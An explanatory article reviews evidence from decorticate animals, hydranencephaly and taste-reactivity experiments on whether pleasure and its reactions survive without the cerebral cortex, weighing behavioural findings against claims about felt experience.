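# Pleasure Without a Cortex: Evidence from Decorticate Animals and Children with Hydranencephaly

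## What does it mean to say that pleasure survives without the cortex?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain's two hemispheres. In people it supports language, self-reflection and abstract thought. Some laboratory mammals live on after surgeons remove it, and some children survive for years with hydranencephaly, a condition that destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth and leaves fluid in their place. Both behave in ways that look like enjoyment. This behavior fits badly with the assumption, long held by most theorists, that experience, including pleasure, arises in the cortex. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether these animals and children enjoy anything.

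When young rats wrestle, one often pins the other on its back. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and tested their play some weeks later. Pairs of these rats pinned each other about half as often as pairs of intact rats did, but they played as vigorously and seemed as keen to start. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022), in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, describe play fighting as highly pleasurable for ordinary rats. The question is whether rats without a cortex enjoy it too.

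Davis and Montag (2019) write in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, a sympathetic review of Jaak Panksepp's work, that mammals, including humans, still experience the basic emotions without a cortex. The philosopher Matthias Michel disagrees in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* He is willing to attribute consciousness to mammals in general because they have a cortex, but he insists that even experiencing a dim light would require something like one. On his view, a rat without a cortex could wrestle and feel nothing, so the two sides can agree on everything the rat does and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

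### The brain from the top down

The cortex makes up about 80 percent of the human brain by volume, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Central Nervous System*, although it is only 1.5 to 3 millimetres thick. Its rear parts handle sight, touch and hearing, and the frontal lobe forms plans and directs action. Most of it is neocortex, a six-layered tissue that only mammals have. Next to this lies the allocortex, an older cortex of three or four layers that has a part in motivation, emotion and some forms of memory. The distinction matters for pleasure because some findings concern only the neocortex. Panksepp's group concluded that the neocortex takes little part in starting play, which leaves open what the allocortex contributes.

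Beneath the cortex lies the subcortex. From the top down, and leaving aside the cerebellum, which coordinates complex movement, it consists of these parts:

- The **basal ganglia**, clusters of nerve cells just under the hemispheres' white matter, control voluntary movement. Parkinson's disease shows what happens when this control fails.
- The **amygdala**, deep in the temporal lobe, belongs to the limbic system, a group of forebrain structures that regulates emotion.
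- The **thalamus** is the gateway through which information from the senses reaches the cortex.
- The **hypothalamus** accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the brain's weight, yet it takes part in feeding, sleep, temperature control, sex and emotional behaviour.
- The **brainstem** consists of the midbrain and the hindbrain. In the roof of the midbrain, the superior colliculus turns the eyes and head towards things. Below it the periaqueductal gray organises behaviour typical of the species, such as defence and mating, and helps to regulate pain. The hindbrain keeps breathing and circulation going.

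Anatomists do not agree on where the brainstem ends. The textbook definition includes the thalamus and hypothalamus, while others assign both to the forebrain. The Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker draws the lines differently in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the main modern statement of the case for feeling below the cortex. He locates basic consciousness in an "upper brainstem" that runs from the roof of the midbrain to the hypothalamus, and he uses "cortex" to include the dorsal thalamus, the large part of the thalamus that serves it. Consciousness without a cortex, in his sense, is therefore also consciousness without most of the thalamus, which is a stronger claim than the title suggests to a reader who takes "cortex" to mean only the outer sheet.

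### How much of the brain is missing

Experimenters have removed the forebrain to different depths, and each preparation has its own name. Hydranencephaly resembles them without matching any.

| Condition | What is missing | What remains in working connection |
|---|---|---|
| Decorticate | Cortex | Basal ganglia and everything below |
| Thalamic | Cortex and basal ganglia | Thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem |
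| Decerebrate | The whole forebrain, which a cut through the brain disconnects | Brainstem only |
| Hydranencephaly | Most of the cerebral hemispheres, in a pattern that varies from child to child | Brainstem, largely intact, and often some remnants of cortex |

Behaviour depends heavily on the depth of the cut. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, compared 10 thalamic rats, 10 decerebrate rats and 12 intact ones. The decerebrate rats sat still and did nothing of their own accord except groom, but a pinch on the tail or a squirt of water could set them running, jumping and climbing. The thalamic rats climbed their cages and examined objects with their snouts, and this behaviour was hard to distinguish from that of normal rats.

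But the rats with more brain left did not always behave more normally. Thalamic rats misdirected their grooming movements and groomed badly, while decerebrate rats groomed well. Decerebrate rats also reacted to tastes much as intact rats do, whereas thalamic rats produced only the rejection movements that bitter quinine normally provokes. Grill and Norgren found no single mechanism that would explain the whole pattern. "An animal without a cortex" is therefore too loose a description to reason from. A thalamic animal keeps all of what Merker calls the upper brainstem, but a decerebrate animal has lost the use of one part of it, the hypothalamus, so a decerebrate animal that felt nothing would not count against his proposal.

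Hydranencephaly differs from all three in its cause. Typically, as Merker describes it, a stroke or similar accident in the womb kills forebrain tissue, the body reabsorbs it, and cerebrospinal fluid fills the space inside a skull of normal shape. The damage follows the territory of particular arteries, whereas a surgeon would follow an anatomical boundary. It also happens before the child has ever used a cortex. Timing may matter a good deal, because adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides are usually diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, awake but without awareness.

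### Three things that might survive

The simplest claim is that *pleasure reactions* survive without the cortex. For example, a decorticate rat licks its lips at sugar, and a child with hydranencephaly smiles at a familiar voice. These reactions can be recorded on camera, but when researchers have observed only behaviour, "affective reaction" is the safer term.

A stronger claim is that the *motivational state* survives, meaning that something inside the animal still drives it to seek the reward. Evidence for this has to go beyond the reaction itself. Panksepp's group looked at whether rats invited play as well as how they wrestled. Davis and Montag report that other experimenters have tested whether animals will work to switch on electrical stimulation of their own brains, or will return to a place where they received it.

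Reaction and motivation do not always go together. *Can they Feel?*, an article on pain and pleasure in patients who cannot communicate, summarises an account of reward by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach. In their account, a reward has a "liking" component (its pleasurable impact), a "wanting" component (the motivation to get it) and a learning component, each with its own brain mechanisms. Wanting includes both conscious desire and an unconscious pull towards the reward, so an animal could be strongly motivated and feel no desire at all.

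The central disputed claim is that *felt pleasure* survives, meaning that there is something it is like to be the animal (philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness) and that the experience is pleasant. Both parts of the claim need support. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* raises the possibility that decorticate animals and children show only "blank" wakefulness, with no content or quality. A creature might also be dimly conscious of light or sound but never feel good or bad.

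The word "liking" makes it easy to mistake a reaction for a feeling. *Can they Feel?* describes liking as the actual pleasure component of reward, whereas *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the brain's pleasure networks, distinguishes the conscious experience from the "liking" reactions that underlie it. In a rat, researchers can observe only the reaction. A report that liking survives the loss of the cortex may therefore be accurate about facial movements without showing whether the animal enjoys anything. Davis and Montag, who have no doubt that mammals feel, concede that nobody can measure feelings directly, even in humans.

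### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part of the brain is *necessary* for feeling if there is no feeling without it, and *sufficient* if, when alive and working, it produces feeling without help from other parts. Everyone in the dispute accepts that some of the brainstem is necessary in a normal human brain. According to Merker, researchers discovered in the late 1940s that damage to certain sites in the midbrain and the pons, part of the hindbrain, can leave an animal drowsy or even comatose. This doesn't show that the brainstem is sufficient, since cutting a lamp's cable also puts out the light, though the cable doesn't produce it. The open question, as Scientific American frames it, is whether the subcortex only powers a conscious cortex or can sustain basic consciousness by itself.

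Removal experiments test necessity. If surgeons remove the cortex and a capacity remains, then that capacity did not need the cortex, at least in that animal. The result also shows that the rest of the brain, as a whole and in a living body, is sufficient for the capacity, but not which part is responsible. To narrow that down, experimenters have to remove more of the brain or damage a small area. Davis and Montag cite lesions in the parafascicular region, a small part of the thalamus, that cut pinning by 73 percent and made rats less inclined to invite play, a larger effect than removing the entire cortex had.

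A capacity can also survive without the cortex and still depend on it for its normal form, so survival doesn't show that the cortex is uninvolved. According to Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010), in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, subcortical mechanisms produce the motivation and movements of play, and the cortex adjusts play to age and circumstance.

The reverse result, in which an animal loses a capacity along with its cortex, is harder to interpret. A discovery by James Sprague in 1966 shows why the loss doesn't prove that the cortex provided the capacity. Removing the rear visual areas of one hemisphere makes a cat unresponsive, apparently permanently, to anything in the opposite half of its visual field. But if the surgeon then also removes the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, or just cuts some of the fibres that join the two colliculi, the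 cat again turns towards moving objects in the "blind" half.

According to Merker, the first operation deprived the colliculus on the damaged side of its normal input from the cortex and left it under strong inhibition from across the midline. The recovery occurred because the second operation partly lifted that inhibition. The cat still cannot tell visual patterns apart, but some of what had looked like a loss of cortical vision came from a disabled midbrain mechanism. Merker applies the same reasoning to adults in a vegetative state. He argues that massive damage to the cortex also disrupts the brainstem mechanisms that normally receive its signals, so these patients' condition does not by itself prove that consciousness is a function of the cortex.

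Brain scans are weaker evidence than removal of the cortex about whether pleasure depends on it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes activity in parts of the human cortex that tracks how pleasant a reward is, but activity in a region can track pleasure without causing it.

### The argument in five steps

The reasoning that leads from a wrestling rat to a general conclusion about pleasure goes as follows.

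1. Affective reactions persist without a cortex.
2. The animals and children feel something pleasant or unpleasant when they react.
3. So felt valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, does not need a cortex.
4. So valence needs much less machinery than cognition does.
5. So something small and cheap could produce pleasure.

Step 1 needs surgery, careful observation and anatomy. Investigators have to compare the animals with intact controls and check how much cortex is gone, which in the children means scans or a post-mortem.

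More observations of that sort will not establish step 2, because those who deny feeling can accept them all. Step 2 needs a way to infer experience from behaviour or brain activity, and the best place to look for one is in people who can say what they feel. Michel says it would shake him if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it when researchers stimulated the subcortex. Focused ultrasound, which may reach deep structures through the skull, could make this test possible. A theory of what feeling is for could also support the inference, provided there were independent reasons to believe the theory.

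Step 2 also assumes that ordinary rats feel. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, sets out four ways to read the experiments. The midbrain may produce experience in both rats and humans. The midbrain may produce it in rats, while the cortex produces it in humans. Humans may have two sources of experience, one of which they share with rats. Or rats may feel nothing even with their brains intact, in which case removing the cortex could not show whether feeling depends on it.

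Step 3 follows for any creature in which the first two steps hold. Extending it to other species, or to people who lose their cortex as adults, requires evidence that their brains divide functions between the cortex and other regions in the same way. For the children, the conclusion also requires evidence that no remaining cortex was responsible for their apparent pleasure.

Step 4 compares two amounts of machinery, so it needs a way to measure them. The simplest measure is size. According to the forum essay, a decorticate rat loses about 40 percent of its brain, including later shrinkage elsewhere, so more than half remains. The comparison also depends on how much cognition survives, since an animal that can still learn has kept some of the machinery for thought along with whatever it has for pleasure. Size may also be the wrong measure, because Merker holds that consciousness depends on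 specific arrangements between parts of the brain and that the quantity of tissue alone does not produce it.

Step 5 goes beyond anything a lesion can test. It requires grounds for thinking that a structure which suffices inside a living animal would still suffice if someone stripped it down and built it separately, and some estimate of the resources needed to do so. Speculation about hedonium, hypothetical matter organised to yield as much pleasure as possible from given resources, depends on this step. The forum essay calls consciousness "neurologically cheap" on the reading in which it evolved twice, once in the midbrain and once in the cortex, but "cheap" there means easy to evolve, and something that evolves easily need not be small.

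## What can animals still do after their cortex is removed?

After many failed attempts, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz kept three dogs alive for months without most of their cerebral hemispheres. In *Der Hund ohne Grosshirn* ("The dog without a cerebrum", 1892), he reported that they walked with adequate coordination but made no purposive movements. He concluded that the mechanisms behind emotional displays lie below the cortex. In her later notes on the paper, *Der Hund ohne Grosshirn (Annotations)*, Irene Loewenfeld recorded that the dog was easier to enrage than usual.

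Walter Cannon and S. W. Britton saw something similar in 1925 in cats whose cortex they had removed. As the anaesthetic wore off, the cats lashed their tails, arched their backs, clawed and tried to bite, with little to provoke them. Cannon and Britton called this display "sham rage". In 1928 Philip Bard removed more and more of the forebrain and found that cats still produced the full display as long as the rear part of the hypothalamus remained connected to the brainstem.

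These experiments located the part of the brain that organises an angry display, but they did not establish whether the cats were angry. Cannon and Britton had no test that could tell an angry cat from one that only behaved angrily. By calling the rage "sham", they assumed that a cat needs a cortex to be angry, which nobody had shown. Calling a decorticate rat's play "joyful" would be the opposite mistake, because it would assume that a rat can feel joy without a cortex.

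Rage is also poor evidence about pleasure. If an animal without a cortex attacks at the slightest touch, that may only mean that the cortex normally suppresses attack. Grill and Norgren found that rats with no working forebrain also attacked more readily than intact rats. Evidence about pleasure has to come from behaviour that healthy animals seek out, and play is the best-studied example.

### Play fighting

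In a play fight, each rat tries to reach the nape of the other's neck and rub it gently with its snout. If the defender rolls onto its back and the attacker stands over it, observers count a pin. Panksepp, Siviy and Normansell describe the usual procedure in *The psychobiology of play*. The experimenter isolates young rats, then puts two of them together and counts the pins.

Panksepp and colleagues used this measure and several others in their 1994 experiments. Pairs of decorticate rats produced fewer and shorter pins, but their play looked essentially normal. The group measured the vigour of play with an electronic activity platform and judged the rats' keenness from separate tests of play solicitation, in which a rat invites a partner to play. When they paired decorticate rats with intact ones, even the number of pins did not differ between decorticate and intact partners.

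The group then looked for the part of the cortex whose removal reduced pinning. Rats that had only their frontal cortex removed as newborns later pinned as often as intact rats, though the pins were shorter when both partners had the same damage. Removing only the parietal cortex, which includes the area for touch, cut pinning by 65 percent. These rats still touched their partners' backs, one sign of an invitation to play, about as often as usual. When the experimenters numbed the front of the rats' backs with xylocaine, a local anaesthetic, pinning fell in intact rats and stopped in the rats without parietal cortex.

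Panksepp's group therefore suggested that clumsier movement and duller touch might explain the fall in pinning. A rat that barely feels a nudge on the neck has less reason to roll over. Siviy and Panksepp had already shown, in *Sensory modulation of juvenile play in rats*, that numbing the backs of rats with intact brains reduced pinning by 35 to 70 percent but left their invitations to play largely unchanged. So a loss of touch can reduce pinning as much as decortication does without weakening the urge to play.

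Oddly, losing only the parietal cortex seems to have reduced pinning more than losing the whole cortex. The two figures come from separate tests, so the difference may mean little, or a damaged cortex could disturb play more than an absent one, much as Sprague's cats recovered some vision after a second lesion.

The mixed pairs also have a weakness. Normal rats will launch playful attacks on a partner that has been drugged so that it can walk around but won't play. An intact rat can therefore keep a play session going almost by itself, so a normal number of pins in a mixed pair doesn't prove that both rats are playing. Finding out requires recording which rat attacks and how the other responds.

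Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992), in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, counted attacks and defences separately and tested each neonatally decorticate rat with both intact and decorticate partners. With either partner, the decorticate rats attacked as often as intact rats and were just as likely to defend themselves when attacked. Pins were still half as common between 25 and 40 days of age, when rats play most, because the young decorticate rats favoured defensive manoeuvres that seldom end with one rat on its back. Adult rats normally defend themselves this way, so the gap in pinning shrank as the intact rats grew up.

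This greatly strengthens the claim that the urge to play survives. A pin requires the attacked rat to roll over, so pins can become less frequent even when both rats are as eager to play as ever. The study also makes numbness a less convincing explanation. If decorticate rats failed to roll over because they couldn't feel the attack, they would often have failed to defend themselves at all, but they defended themselves as often as intact rats did.

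Pellis and colleagues suggest that the cortex keeps young rats from escalating their defence during play, which prolongs the phase in which they wrestle belly to belly. If that contact is a large part of what makes play rewarding, decorticate rats may get less reward from each bout, even though they start as many as intact rats do. Counting attacks can't measure this. A better test would be whether decorticate rats will press a lever or cross an unpleasant floor to reach a playmate, and whether they do so as readily as intact rats.

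Some small lesions below the cortex, such as those in the parafascicular area of the thalamus, do seem to reduce the urge to play. In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp studied these lesions and damage to the dorsomedial thalamus in 54 young rats. The dorsomedial damage reduced pinning by 33 percent but made each pin last about twice as long, so pinning alone is a poor guide to how much a rat wants to play.

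### Everyday life, mating and care of the young

The most complete account of how decorticate rats live is a 1990 review by the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw. According to Merker, who relies on it, a casual visitor to an animal house would not pick out a decorticate rat, although an experienced observer could identify one by its posture, movement and appearance. After recovering from surgery, the rats stand, rear, climb, hang from bars and sleep in normal postures. They also swim, eat, groom and defend themselves, with some differences in detail.

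Some of the differences between decorticate rats and other rats are easy to miss. Decorticate rats control their tongues and jaws poorly, groom in unusual postures, and use their forepaws more when they swim. They also fail to hoard food. This could matter for the question of pleasure, since a rat that hoards is working for a reward it will enjoy later. But rats carry the food they hoard in their mouths, so poor jaw control may be part of the explanation.

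Male decorticate rats can mate. Whishaw and Kolb (1985), in *The mating movements of male decorticate rats*, analysed the movements in detail and found many of them normal. But the males' success depended heavily on the females, which regulated the approaches. Mixed pairs in play present the same difficulty, because a competent partner can compensate for much of the other's impairment. Merker adds that decorticate rats omit parts of the normal mating sequence and perform others abnormally.

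The usual measure of sexual behaviour in female rats is lordosis, the arched posture with which a receptive female allows a male to mount. Carter, Witt and colleagues (1982), in *Neonatal decortication and adult female sexual behavior*, removed the neocortex and the neighbouring cingulate cortex four days after birth and tested the rats as adults. Males mounted them at least as often as they mounted intact females. After six days of low doses of an oestrogen, the decorticate females showed lordosis less readily than intact females. Adding progesterone markedly increased their response, which shows that the behaviour was still under hormonal control, though it stayed below normal. But lordosis is a response to touch, so it is weaker evidence of motivation than an invitation to play.

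Female rats that lose their cortex as newborns can also raise young. They care for their pups less well than intact mothers do, but Merker reports that the care is good enough for pups to reach maturity. Raising pups takes weeks of sustained behaviour directed at other animals, which is hard to reconcile with Goltz's description of a creature without purposive movement.

Bjursten and colleagues removed the cortex from both sides of the brain in newborn kittens and followed them into adulthood (*Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, 1976). The cats ate, drank and groomed adequately. Females mated and looked after their kittens. The cats found their way around by sight and touch, and two of them learned to choose between visual patterns in a T-shaped maze.

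### Learning

Ivan Pavlov (1927), in *Pathological disturbances of the cortex, result of surgical interference (continued)*, concluded that removing the whole cortex turns a dog into a "comparatively simple reflex machine". Such a dog kept its inborn reflexes, but Pavlov believed it could not learn. If he had been right, it would be much harder to argue that decorticate animals pursue rewards, because doing so usually involves learning how to get them.

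Later experiments on other species contradict him. The psychologist David Oakley reviewed the comparative evidence and concluded that mammals can learn without a neocortex. Merker cites Oakley for the finding that decorticate rats do as well as intact ones on several learning tests. Rats and rabbits without a neocortex can learn to perform an action for a reward, and such rats can still adjust their actions to the passage of time, though less well than intact rats.

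Decorticate rats also learn, apparently very quickly, to avoid an object that gives them electric shocks. Unlike intact rats, they don't bury the object in sawdust, and Whishaw suspected that they lacked the motor skill. They have more serious trouble with some complex tasks and with abstract reasoning about places, although they can find their way around landmarks.

Switching the cortex off temporarily has a more drastic effect than removing it. Richard W. Thompson applied a strong potassium chloride solution, which causes "spreading depression" that suppresses activity in the cortex for three to five hours. Rats under spreading depression needed almost eight times as many trials to learn a task as rats with a working cortex. But they needed fewer trials if they had first learned the task with their cortex working than if they had no earlier training. Thompson took this to mean that the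 subcortex learns something of its own while the cortex is learning.

Rats with a permanent lesion may do better than rats whose cortex is temporarily silenced because they have had time to adjust. The rats in Thompson's experiments had to learn within hours of losing their cortex, while an animal decorticated as a newborn has weeks or months to organise its behaviour without one. A sudden loss may also disrupt regions that used to receive signals from the cortex. Temporary silencing is therefore a poor guide to what the subcortex can do in the long run. Because long-term survivors may have adapted to the loss, their behaviour doesn't reliably show how much the subcortex normally does in an intact animal.

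### Age at surgery and the extent of the lesion

The rats in both play studies had lost their cortex as newborns, so the experiments show that a rat can grow up to play without ever having had a working cortex. It would take a separate experiment to show that a rat that grew up using its cortex can still play after losing it.

In rats, the age at which the cortex is removed may not matter much. Kolb and Whishaw found in 1981 that removing it in infancy and in adulthood caused comparable losses in both learned and species-typical behaviour. Surgery in adulthood can still have severe effects. In an older experiment, 22 intact male rats and 24 missing part of their cortex each had seven tests with receptive females. All had grown up in isolation. Of the intact males, 68 percent copulated, compared with 25 percent of the others, and the more cortex the rats had lost, the fewer of them copulated.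 Males that had surgery after gaining sexual experience did about as badly.

Age matters more in monkeys, at least for some kinds of thinking. In *Functions of the neostriatum*, Ivan Divac (1980) reviewed experiments on how the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, depends on the cortex. Some used tasks in which a monkey must remember something over a delay before it responds. Adult monkeys that lose the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, usually cannot relearn these tasks. Monkeys that lost it in infancy performed as well at age two as unoperated monkeys of the same age. Those that also lost the connected part of the striatum in infancy performed worse, which suggests that the others had relied on the striatum. Divac concluded that what the striatum can do without the cortex depends on species and age.

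Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, judges that the subcortex, together with the body and its environment, is enough for behaviour that suggests basic experience. He also stresses that much depends on how an individual develops. A brain that has grown up without a cortex may use its remaining parts in ways that an adult brain cannot after a sudden injury.

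Surgeons could confirm how much of the cortex they had removed only after the animal died, by slicing and examining its brain. Some early investigators published diagrams of the damage to the surface but described the deeper damage only vaguely. Complete removal is difficult, particularly in animals with a folded cortex, such as cats and dogs, because much of the tissue lies hidden in the grooves. A rat's cortex is smooth. Divac looked for experiments that directly compared decorticate animals with animals that had also lost the striatum. He found only two from the preceding 50 years that had satisfactory reports on the brain tissue.

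Researchers often left some cortex in place deliberately. Villablanca and Marcus note in *EEG and behavioral studies of chronic cats without neocortex and striatum* that earlier researchers did not always state how much they removed, and that most seem to have removed only the neocortex. Carter's group also removed the cingulate cortex. Many "decorticate" animals therefore kept parts of the older cortex, along with the amygdala and other structures involved in emotion. The experiments show that play, mating and maternal care do not need the neocortex, but they do not rule out a contribution from this older tissue.

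### Removing more than the cortex

Removing more of the forebrain is one way to test for such a contribution. Removing the striatum with the cortex usually also damages neighbouring structures involved in emotion, and the thalamus then degenerates almost entirely. Divac put "thalamic" in quotation marks because the highest part of such a brain that is largely preserved is really the hypothalamus.

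Villablanca and Marcus studied five cats of this kind over several months. The cats walked on the second day after surgery, and for the next six weeks they could hardly stop. One walked for 17 hours without a break. Some fought, hissed and growled when anyone held them back. They remained irritable for months, and a sudden noise or firm brushing could make them growl. They slept very little. They reacted to light but showed no other sign of sight, and they bumped into objects. They could still lick and swallow, but the experimenters had to feed them by tube.

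In other respects, these cats seemed to have preferences. When Villablanca and Marcus put them on a hard, cold floor with a small soft pad, they always found the cats on the pad later. Cats that shared an enclosure tended to gather together. After two or three months, they often mewed softly and made kneading movements. These look like contentment in a healthy cat, but in these cats noise or handling intensified both behaviors. The move to the pad is slightly better evidence, since each cat ended up in the more comfortable place. But an animal that keeps moving until the ground feels warm would also end up there, even if it didn't like the pad.

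A different lesion produced much clearer signs of pleasure. Divac describes cats that had lost only the caudate nucleus, a large part of the striatum, and still had their cortex. They persistently approached and followed people, other cats and even objects, purring, kneading and rubbing against them. Removing the whole cortex has never produced this "compulsory approach". Divac suggests that the striatum might have functions that don't depend on the cortex, or that its loss might leave other forebrain regions without their usual restraint. In either case, the basal ganglia strongly influence how readily a cat displays affection, so we can't determine the effects of losing the cortex alone from an animal that has lost both.

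Rats cope better than cats with the loss of the cortex and striatum. They are better coordinated, can gnaw, and make some grooming movements, although they never eat on their own. They can also learn for a reward, as Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély reported in 1973 and again in a longer paper, *The thalamic rat* (1974). Their rats had lost most of the forebrain and had an electrode in the hypothalamus that delivered a current intact rats will work to obtain. The experimenters switched on the current when a rat made a chosen simple movement, and the rats learned to make that movement more often.

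A fixed reflex would not explain this, because the rat's behaviour changed according to its consequences. These rats had also lost more of the brain than the animals in the studies of play, including most of the structures that ordinary decortication spares. The result is limited as evidence of pleasure, however. Electrical stimulation can make an animal more active in general, so an experimenter has to check that the rewarded movement increases more than others do. And a current that strengthens a movement, or makes the animal want more stimulation, does not necessarily produce liking.

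*Hypothalamic self-stimulation in rats with one hemisphere isolated anterior to the midbrain* describes a more elaborate operation, which removed the telencephalon (the cortex, basal ganglia and amygdala) on one side of the brain and cut the forebrain off from the brainstem on the other.

The rats in this 1983 study, which were missing the telencephalon on one side, kept stimulating themselves through electrodes on either side. The hypothalamus on the damaged side had no hemisphere on that side to support it. But the opposite hemisphere remained, and signals may have crossed between the two sides, so this is weaker evidence than learning in rats that had lost most of the forebrain on both sides.

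Decerebrate rats, which Woods described in 1964, do much less than decorticate rats. They do almost nothing of their own accord except groom. Merker cites Woods's paper alongside Whishaw's review as evidence about rodents without a cortex, although the two kinds of rat behave very differently.

| Animal and lesion | What it still does | What it loses or does badly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat without neocortex | Plays, mates, raises young, swims, climbs, learns to avoid shocks | Tongue and jaw control, hoarding, some complex learning | Merker; Panksepp and colleagues |
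| Cat without cortex from infancy | Eats, grooms, mates and mothers (females), learns a visual choice | Some skills, to a degree that varies with age at surgery | Bjursten and colleagues; Divac |
| Rat without cortex and striatum | Walks, climbs, gnaws, learns simple movements for hypothalamic stimulation | Eating of its own accord, effective grooming | Divac; Huston and Borbély |
| Cat without cortex and striatum | Walks, licks, mews, settles on a soft pad | Eating unaided, mating, visual guidance, most sleep | Villablanca and Marcus; Divac |
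| Decerebrate rat | Grooms well; runs, jumps, climbs or attacks when provoked | Nearly all other spontaneous activity | Grill and Norgren |

Rats kept more of their behaviour than cats did at each level where Divac could compare them. He inferred that the striatum and brainstem depend less on the regions above them in rats than in cats or adult monkeys. What a rat can do without a cortex is therefore an uncertain guide to what a human brain could do without one.

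## Which brain circuits below the cortex generate pleasure reactions?

Most of what researchers know about the brain's pleasure reactions comes from experiments on taste. Sugar water on the tongue triggers mouth and face movements that researchers can film, even in newborns. Berridge (2003), in *Pleasures of the brain*, writes that babies given sugar smack their lips, stick out their tongues rhythmically, relax the middle of the face and occasionally smile. Bitter quinine makes them gape, grimace, flail their hands and shake their heads.

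Apes, monkeys and rats make many of the same movements as human babies. Great apes resemble babies most closely, followed by monkeys and then rats, but the timing of the tongue movements follows the same rule in rats as in primates. Berridge takes this as a sign that all these species may have inherited the reactions, and similar brain circuits for producing them, from a common ancestor.

### The taste reactivity test

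In the mid-1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren wanted to study feeding in rats missing so much of the brain that they no longer approached food. Grill (2014) recalls in *Ingestive Classics* that they therefore implanted a tube that opened at the front of the rat's mouth. They squirted in tiny amounts of sugar, salt, acid or quinine solution and examined video of the rats frame by frame.

The method has changed little since. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, infused one millilitre of weak sugar solution over a minute and filmed the rat's face from below using a mirror. They counted three movements as "liking" reactions: rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions and licking of the paws. They counted gapes, head shakes, face washing, chin rubbing and flailing of the forelimbs as "disgust". A rat may lick its paws for half a minute but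 gape for only an instant, so they scored the movements in standard blocks of time to give frequent and rare movements equal weight. A review, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, also describes neutral reactions, such as letting the liquid drip out of the mouth.

Licking and gaping aren't tied to particular tastes, as they would be if sugar simply triggered licking and quinine simply triggered gaping, the way a tap on the knee triggers a kick. Mildly salty water can produce much the same face as sugar, and strong salt much the same face as quinine, so an observer who sees only the face cannot tell which substance caused it.

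The reaction to the same taste can also reverse. Grill and Norgren gave intact rats sugar and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When these rats next tasted sugar, they rejected it with the movements that quinine normally provokes. Because the sugar was the same, the change must have occurred in the brain.

People who vomit after a meal often come to find the food disgusting, whereas people who get cramps or diarrhoea eat less of it but still say that it tastes good. Grill later worked with Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin to look for a similar difference in rats. They followed a new sugary taste with lithium chloride in one group, an electric shock to the feet in another, and lactose, which upsets the lower gut, in a third. All three groups then avoided the taste to about the same degree, but only the lithium group gaped at it. The others still licked and swallowed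 when the experimenters put it in their mouths. This is strong evidence that the test measures something other than willingness to eat, and that what it measures changes under the same conditions as people's reports of how food tastes.

Hunger also affects pleasure reactions. In a separate study, Berridge tested rats' reactions to sweet, bittersweet and plain water in five states of hunger and fullness. Full rats made fewer positive reactions than normal. Rats that had gone 48 hours without food made more, although 24 hours without food had no such effect. *Taste reactivity in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* warns against any simple rule linking hunger to these reactions, because they depend on where a rat is in its cycle of meals and change from one minute to the next.

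### Taste reactions in rats with only a brainstem

Decerebrate rats react to tastes much as intact rats do, so the circuits that produce liking and disgust reactions must lie in the brainstem.

The brainstem on its own can adjust its reaction to a taste according to the state of the body, but it apparently needs the forebrain to adjust to what happened after the last meal. *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* (Grill and Norgren, 1978) reports that hungry decerebrate rats, like intact rats, accepted a taste that they had rejected when full. But when illness from lithium chloride repeatedly followed a new taste, the intact rats came to reject it, while the decerebrate rats kept accepting it.

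Thalamic rats keep more of the brain than decerebrate rats, yet they reject even sugar. This difference cannot come from an inability to make licking movements, since thalamic rats also have the brainstem that produces those movements in decerebrate rats. Grill suggests that signals descending from higher regions influence whether the brainstem accepts or rejects a taste. He points to rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus, which reject sugar soon after experimenters feed them by tube but react normally when hungry. However, recent feeding alone is unlikely to explain the thalamic rats' behaviour, because decerebrate rats don't eat or drink on their own either and still accept sugar.

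Babies with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops, provide a human parallel to the decerebrate rats. The physiologist Jacob Steiner reported in 1973 that these newborns make the same basic faces to sweet, sour and bitter tastes as healthy newborns. So a baby can look pleased by sugar without a working cortex. Even in a healthy baby, the expression is a poor guide to whether the cortex contributed, because the brainstem could produce the same face on its own.

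### Sites that increase liking

Berridge and his colleagues inject drugs into different parts of intact rat brains to find out which parts influence these reactions. They implant a thin tube in the brain of an anaesthetised rat, let the rat recover, and later put a droplet of drug through the tube just before a taste test. Sites where the drug increases the number of liking reactions are called "hedonic hotspots". The researchers judge how far the drug's effect has spread partly by looking for Fos, a protein that nerve cells make when their activity changes.

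The best-known hotspot is in the **nucleus accumbens**, a part of the striatum near the front of the brain. It has a core and a surrounding shell. In *Hedonic hot spot in nucleus accumbens shell*, Pecina and Berridge (2005) injected DAMGO, a drug that activates one type of opioid receptor, at many places in the inner part of the shell. Rats ate more wherever it was injected, but their liking for sugar increased only when it was injected within about a cubic millimetre towards the front and top. *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a news item from NIDA, the US drug research institute, reports that injections there produced two to four times as many positive reactions to sugar as injections elsewhere in the inner shell. They also cut negative reactions to a bitter taste by 25 percent.

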